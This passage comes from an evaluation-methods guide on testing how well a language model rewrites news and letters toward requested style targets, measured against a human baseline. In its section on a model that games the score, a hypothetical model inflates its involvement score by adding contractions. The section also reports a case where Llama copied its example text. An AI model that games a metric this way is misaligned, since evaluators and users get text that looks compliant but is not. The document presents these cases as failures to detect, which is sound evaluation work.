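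The last choice in this step is the unit of measurement. In the example, each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the text's own register. A news article at +1 on involvement is chattier than most news but still much less chatty than an ordinary letter. This unit suits a user who wants a chattier article that still reads like news.

### How the attributes vary together in each register

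Suppose involvement and narrativity correlate at 0.4 in the news articles and −0.4 in the letters. Human-interest stories quote people and recount what happened to them, while reports on interest rates do neither, so the two attributes rise together in news. In letters, one tends to fall as the other rises, because some letters recount a holiday in the past tense and others ask questions and discuss the writer's present worries.

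Combining the registers would hide this difference. If letters average three standard deviations above news on involvement and one above it on narrativity, the correlation across all 2,000 texts is 0.37. That is close to the correlation within news but opposite in sign to the correlation within letters.

Some of the negative correlation in letters comes from the features themselves. Changing "I think she knows" to "I thought she knew" replaces two present tense verbs, which count towards involvement, with two past tense verbs, which count towards narrativity. The MFTE can report each tense as a percentage of finite verbs instead of a rate per hundred words, which makes this trade-off easy to see. If 70 percent of finite verbs are past tense, at most 30 percent can be present tense.

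To study such interactions in a model's output, Elgaar and Amiri (*LingGen*, 2026) trained a small language model to write texts with given values for up to 40 features, such as the number of clauses. They then tested whether adding one feature to a request made another easier or harder to control. Specifying the number of sentences helped the model control the number of words per sentence, but specifying the proportion of different words made it worse at hitting targets for text length and reading level. These results come from one model, so the tester needs the human corpus to find out whether writers face the same conflicts.

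### Common, rare and unattested requests

The tester takes articles and letters that are average on both attributes and chooses some targets. For each target, the tester counts the human texts in the register that lie within half a standard deviation of it. The counts in the table are roughly what the correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 would produce if the scores were normally distributed.

| Request | Target for involvement | Target for narrativity | Matching news articles | Matching letters |
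|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattier and more of a story | +1.5 | +1.5 | 27 | 4 |
| Chattier and less of a story | +1.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Much chattier and much less of a story | +2 | −2 | 0 | 8 |

If the tester calls a combination common when at least ten texts in a thousand match it, "chattier and less of a story" is common in letters but rare in news. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the tester should set it before seeing any model's results. The distance that adjusts for correlation would rank the requests in the same order, but with a count the tester can also read the matching texts. The four matching news articles might all be advice columns, for instance, which address the reader and tell no story. The combination would then be possible, but perhaps only for some subjects.

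An unattested target may still be possible. Even if 3 in every 1,000 news articles matched the third target, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5 percent of the time.

Elgaar and Amiri ensure that every request is feasible by taking their targets from real texts. They measure a text that the model hasn't seen and ask for some or all of its feature values, so at least one person has already written something with that combination. However, these targets will mostly be common combinations, so a tester who wants to know how a model handles unusual requests has to look for rare texts deliberately.

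### Giving people and models the same task

Twenty journalists each take five of 100 average news articles and rewrite them once for each of the three requests. They may not use AI, and they have to keep the facts and the approximate length. The model rewrites the same 100 articles under the same instructions. At half an hour per rewrite, the human baseline takes 150 hours, which is probably why few benchmarks have one.

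The human writers and the model should be given the request in the same form. If the request is only "chattier", neither is told how much chattier the text should be, so the writers' results include the error caused by a vague request.

Numerical targets are more exact, but they don't always help models. Olar (2025), in *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, targets for ten features at once. Each target consisted of the feature's average, minimum and maximum across 1,000 CNN articles or 1,000 Yelp reviews. For the CNN targets, the models had to reword a passage from the eighteenth-century novel *Tristram Shandy*. The instructions brought all five models closer to the target word count. Results on more abstract features were mixed. Three models moved closer to the target Flesch-Kincaid grade and two moved further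 away.

Longer texts tend to have more sentences and a wider range of verbs and adjectives, so a model that followed only the length instruction would also have moved towards several of the other targets. Olar notes that testing all ten features together is a limitation, because the results can't show the effect of each individual instruction.

A tester can also show the model an example of the desired style. In an experiment by Yang and Carpuat, Llama 3.2 3B first analysed an example "in terms of dimensions of register variation according to Douglas Biber". It then summarised the analysis as a list of adjectives and rewrote the source text to fit them. In a contrastive version, it first described how the example differed from the source text. The table gives the results for sentences about entertainment and music from Rao and Tetreault's collection. A classifier judged whether each rewrite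 had the requested formality, and another model scored how well the rewrite kept the meaning, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Became formal | Meaning kept | Became informal | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to imitate the example | 48% | 0.38 | 87% | 0.36 |
| Adjectives without register analysis | 55% | 0.28 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Register analysis | 35% | 0.58 | 71% | 0.54 |
| Contrastive register analysis | 89% | 0.55 | 48% | 0.54 |
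| Rewrites by people | 92% | 0.88 | 83% | 0.79 |

Register analysis helped the model keep the meaning, perhaps because it led to fewer adjectives such as "sarcastic" and "opinionated", which can lead to changes in content. But people still kept the meaning much better than the model did, and without the last row, a reader might take 0.55 for a good score.

The contrastive version did well at making sentences formal because the formal examples were formal only by comparison with the informal ones. Without that comparison, Llama often described the formal examples as informal and moved the text in the wrong direction. The informal examples were full of slang and abbreviations, so they were clearly informal without a comparison, and adding one seems to have made the model's output worse.

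Mentioning Biber in a prompt does not ensure that the text changes along dimensions like his. Yang and Carpuat also had the model imitate Reddit users and compared the results on dimensions derived from Reddit posts. On their scale, 1 means that two texts depart from the average in the same direction, and 0.5 means that their directions are unrelated. With randomly chosen authors, the unchanged source texts scored 0.50, register analysis 0.53 and the contrastive version 0.47. The model was small, and a stronger one might use the analysis better. In the news example, the tester uses plain words, as users do.

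### Scoring with unlike methods

The first score comes from the feature counts. The score for a single 400-word article is too noisy, so the tester averages the scores of the 100 rewrites for each request. For "chattier and less of a story", the people's rewrites average +1.5 on involvement and −1.0 on narrativity, and the model's average +1.5 and −0.7. Both reach the target for involvement, but people miss the narrativity target by 0.5 standard deviations and the model by 0.8.

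Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the tester should also report how much the rewrites by people and by the model each vary.

For the second score, readers compare a person's rewrite and the model's rewrite of the same article, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that is more of a story. To avoid a halo effect, different readers judge which is chattier. With two attributes and two methods, the tester can also use a multitrait-multimethod table to check that the scores distinguish chattiness from storytelling.

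Suppose readers pick the model's version as more of a story in 65 of the 100 pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 74 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the readers' choices agree with the counts of past tense verbs and pronouns. If they had picked it in only 52 pairs, the difference in counts would be real but too slight for readers to notice reliably.

Argamon proposes evaluating generated text with register classifiers, alongside studies of how users perceive it. For example, a classifier could check whether a news article rewritten to be chattier still resembles news or now resembles a letter. But a classifier that uses Biber's features would share many of the dimension scores' errors, so it could not replace the user studies.

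The tester also needs to check that the rewrite keeps the article's content, because the easiest way to make an article less narrative is to delete the events it reports.

### What a gap of 0.3 means

Elgaar and Amiri's results show that an error is hard to interpret without a baseline. They standardised every feature and reported the average squared difference between target and output. Their small model averaged 1.08, the best of the methods they tested, and a prompted Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.11. If the output is unrelated to the target, the expected squared difference is 2, because target and output each have a variance of 1. The small model scored 2.00 without any control. If every output were average on every feature, the expected squared difference would be 1.

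On this measure, the best method was therefore slightly worse than a hypothetical text with an average value for every feature. Yet it missed the requested number of words by only 1.8 on average, compared with 14.1 without control, so it must have controlled some features well and others badly, which the overall average doesn't show. Llama's error of 3.11 is worse than the expected error for unrelated text, but asking a model to match dozens of numerical values in at most 100 tokens is a poor test of how it responds to ordinary requests.

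A human baseline is a more useful reference point than either of these. The table gives the results for the news articles in the example, in standard deviations.

| Request | Type | People's miss | Model's miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattier and more of a story | Common | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chattier and less of a story | Rare | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Much chattier and much less of a story | Unattested | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

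Suppose the difference between the person's and the model's narrativity scores varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 articles, the standard error of the average difference is 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1, and the 95 percent interval for the rare request runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, so the tester can conclude that the model did worse than these journalists on this request. With 25 articles, the tester could not conclude this, because the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero. The real intervals would be somewhat wider, because each journalist's five articles are likely to share that person's habits.

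The model's miss grew by 0.5 between the common request and the rare one, but people's grew by 0.3, so much of the model's increase probably reflects the difficulty of the request. The remaining 0.2 has an interval from about −0.1 to 0.5, which is too wide to show that the model has special trouble with rare combinations. Without the human baseline, the tester would have attributed the whole 0.5 to the model.

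The baseline is an average over twenty journalists, so it also doesn't show that a miss of 0.5 is unavoidable. If the best of them came within 0.1 of the target, the target is reachable and most of the model's miss was avoidable. The tester should therefore report the best writer's result as well as the average, but only if that writer did equally well on a second set of articles, because the best of twenty may just have been lucky on the first.

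For the unattested request, people missed by 1.1 and the model by 1.2. We can conclude little about the model from this result, because the request may have been impossible for these articles. If people had missed by only 0.2, they would have shown that the combination is possible despite its absence from the corpus, and the model's miss of 1.2 would be a clear failure.

### A model that games the score

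A model can raise its involvement score by adding contractions without otherwise making an article chattier. Suppose news articles' scores on Biber's first dimension have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the requested rise of 1.5 standard deviations is 6 points. If contractions have a standard deviation of 20 per thousand words in the reference corpus, adding 24 of them to a 400-word article raises their rate by 60 per thousand and the score by 3 points. Half the requested change then comes from one of the dimension's 28 features.

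The tester can detect this by leaving one feature at a time out of the score. If people's rewrites gained only 0.4 points from contractions, leaving contractions out would lower their average from +1.5 to +1.4, while the model's would drop from +1.5 to +0.75. Readers should also notice, since an article full of "it'd" and "there've" sounds odd rather than chatty.

A tester can limit the reward for repetition by recording only whether a feature is present, which BiberPlus can do. If the tester divides the article into four 100-word stretches, six contractions in a stretch count the same as one. But a model could then score well by putting one example of every involved feature into each stretch, so the tester would still need readers.

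Yang and Carpuat found a case in which copying inflated a model's score. They asked Llama to simplify medical summaries by imitating an example. The plain request lowered the average reading grade from 12.8 to 11.8, close to the examples' 11.7, but the output's word overlap with the example was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for simplifications by people. Contrastive register analysis reached a grade of 11.5 with an overlap of 0.25. A tester who shows a model an example should therefore always measure how much of it the model repeats.

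### A reference corpus that doesn't fit

Suppose a shop uses the benchmark to choose a model for answering customers, and the tester takes personal letters as the human standard. A reply that customers find friendly may score far below the letters' average for involvement, because letters to friends contain many more private thoughts and questions. The model would then seem unable to write chattily, even though its reply suited the situation.

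The tester can check the fit by scoring some real replies by the shop's staff before testing any model. If the replies average two standard deviations below the letters, the corpus is wrong for this purpose. It may also be wrong if readers approve of the human rewrites but the rewrites' feature counts are far from the target.

In Olar's experiment, models had to reword Oscar Wilde's "Sonnet to Liberty" to match the average features of Yelp reviews. Most results ended up further from the targets with the feature instructions than without them. Olar suggests that the poem was too different from an average review for the models to make the change. People might have failed too, since a faithful paraphrase of a poem about liberty has little in common with a restaurant review. Without human attempts to compare, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the models.

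### A baseline that excuses too much

If the people in the baseline write badly, a poor model will look good. Suppose crowd workers replace the journalists and miss the rare target by 0.9. The model, which misses by 0.8, now does better than the humans, although its articles haven't changed. The tester should choose writers who do this kind of work and report who they were, since "human level" means little otherwise.

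Even skilled writers may fail at something users need. A hospital might want discharge letters that are chatty enough to reassure patients but precise about their medicines. If doctors and the model both miss the target by 1.0, the model's excess error is zero, but patients who misunderstand its letters are still at risk.

The tester can reveal this failure only by reporting the model's full error alongside the excess and asking the intended readers whether the text serves its purpose. The excess error helps a researcher judge whether the model controls style worse than people do, but the hospital needs to know whether patients understand when to take their pills.
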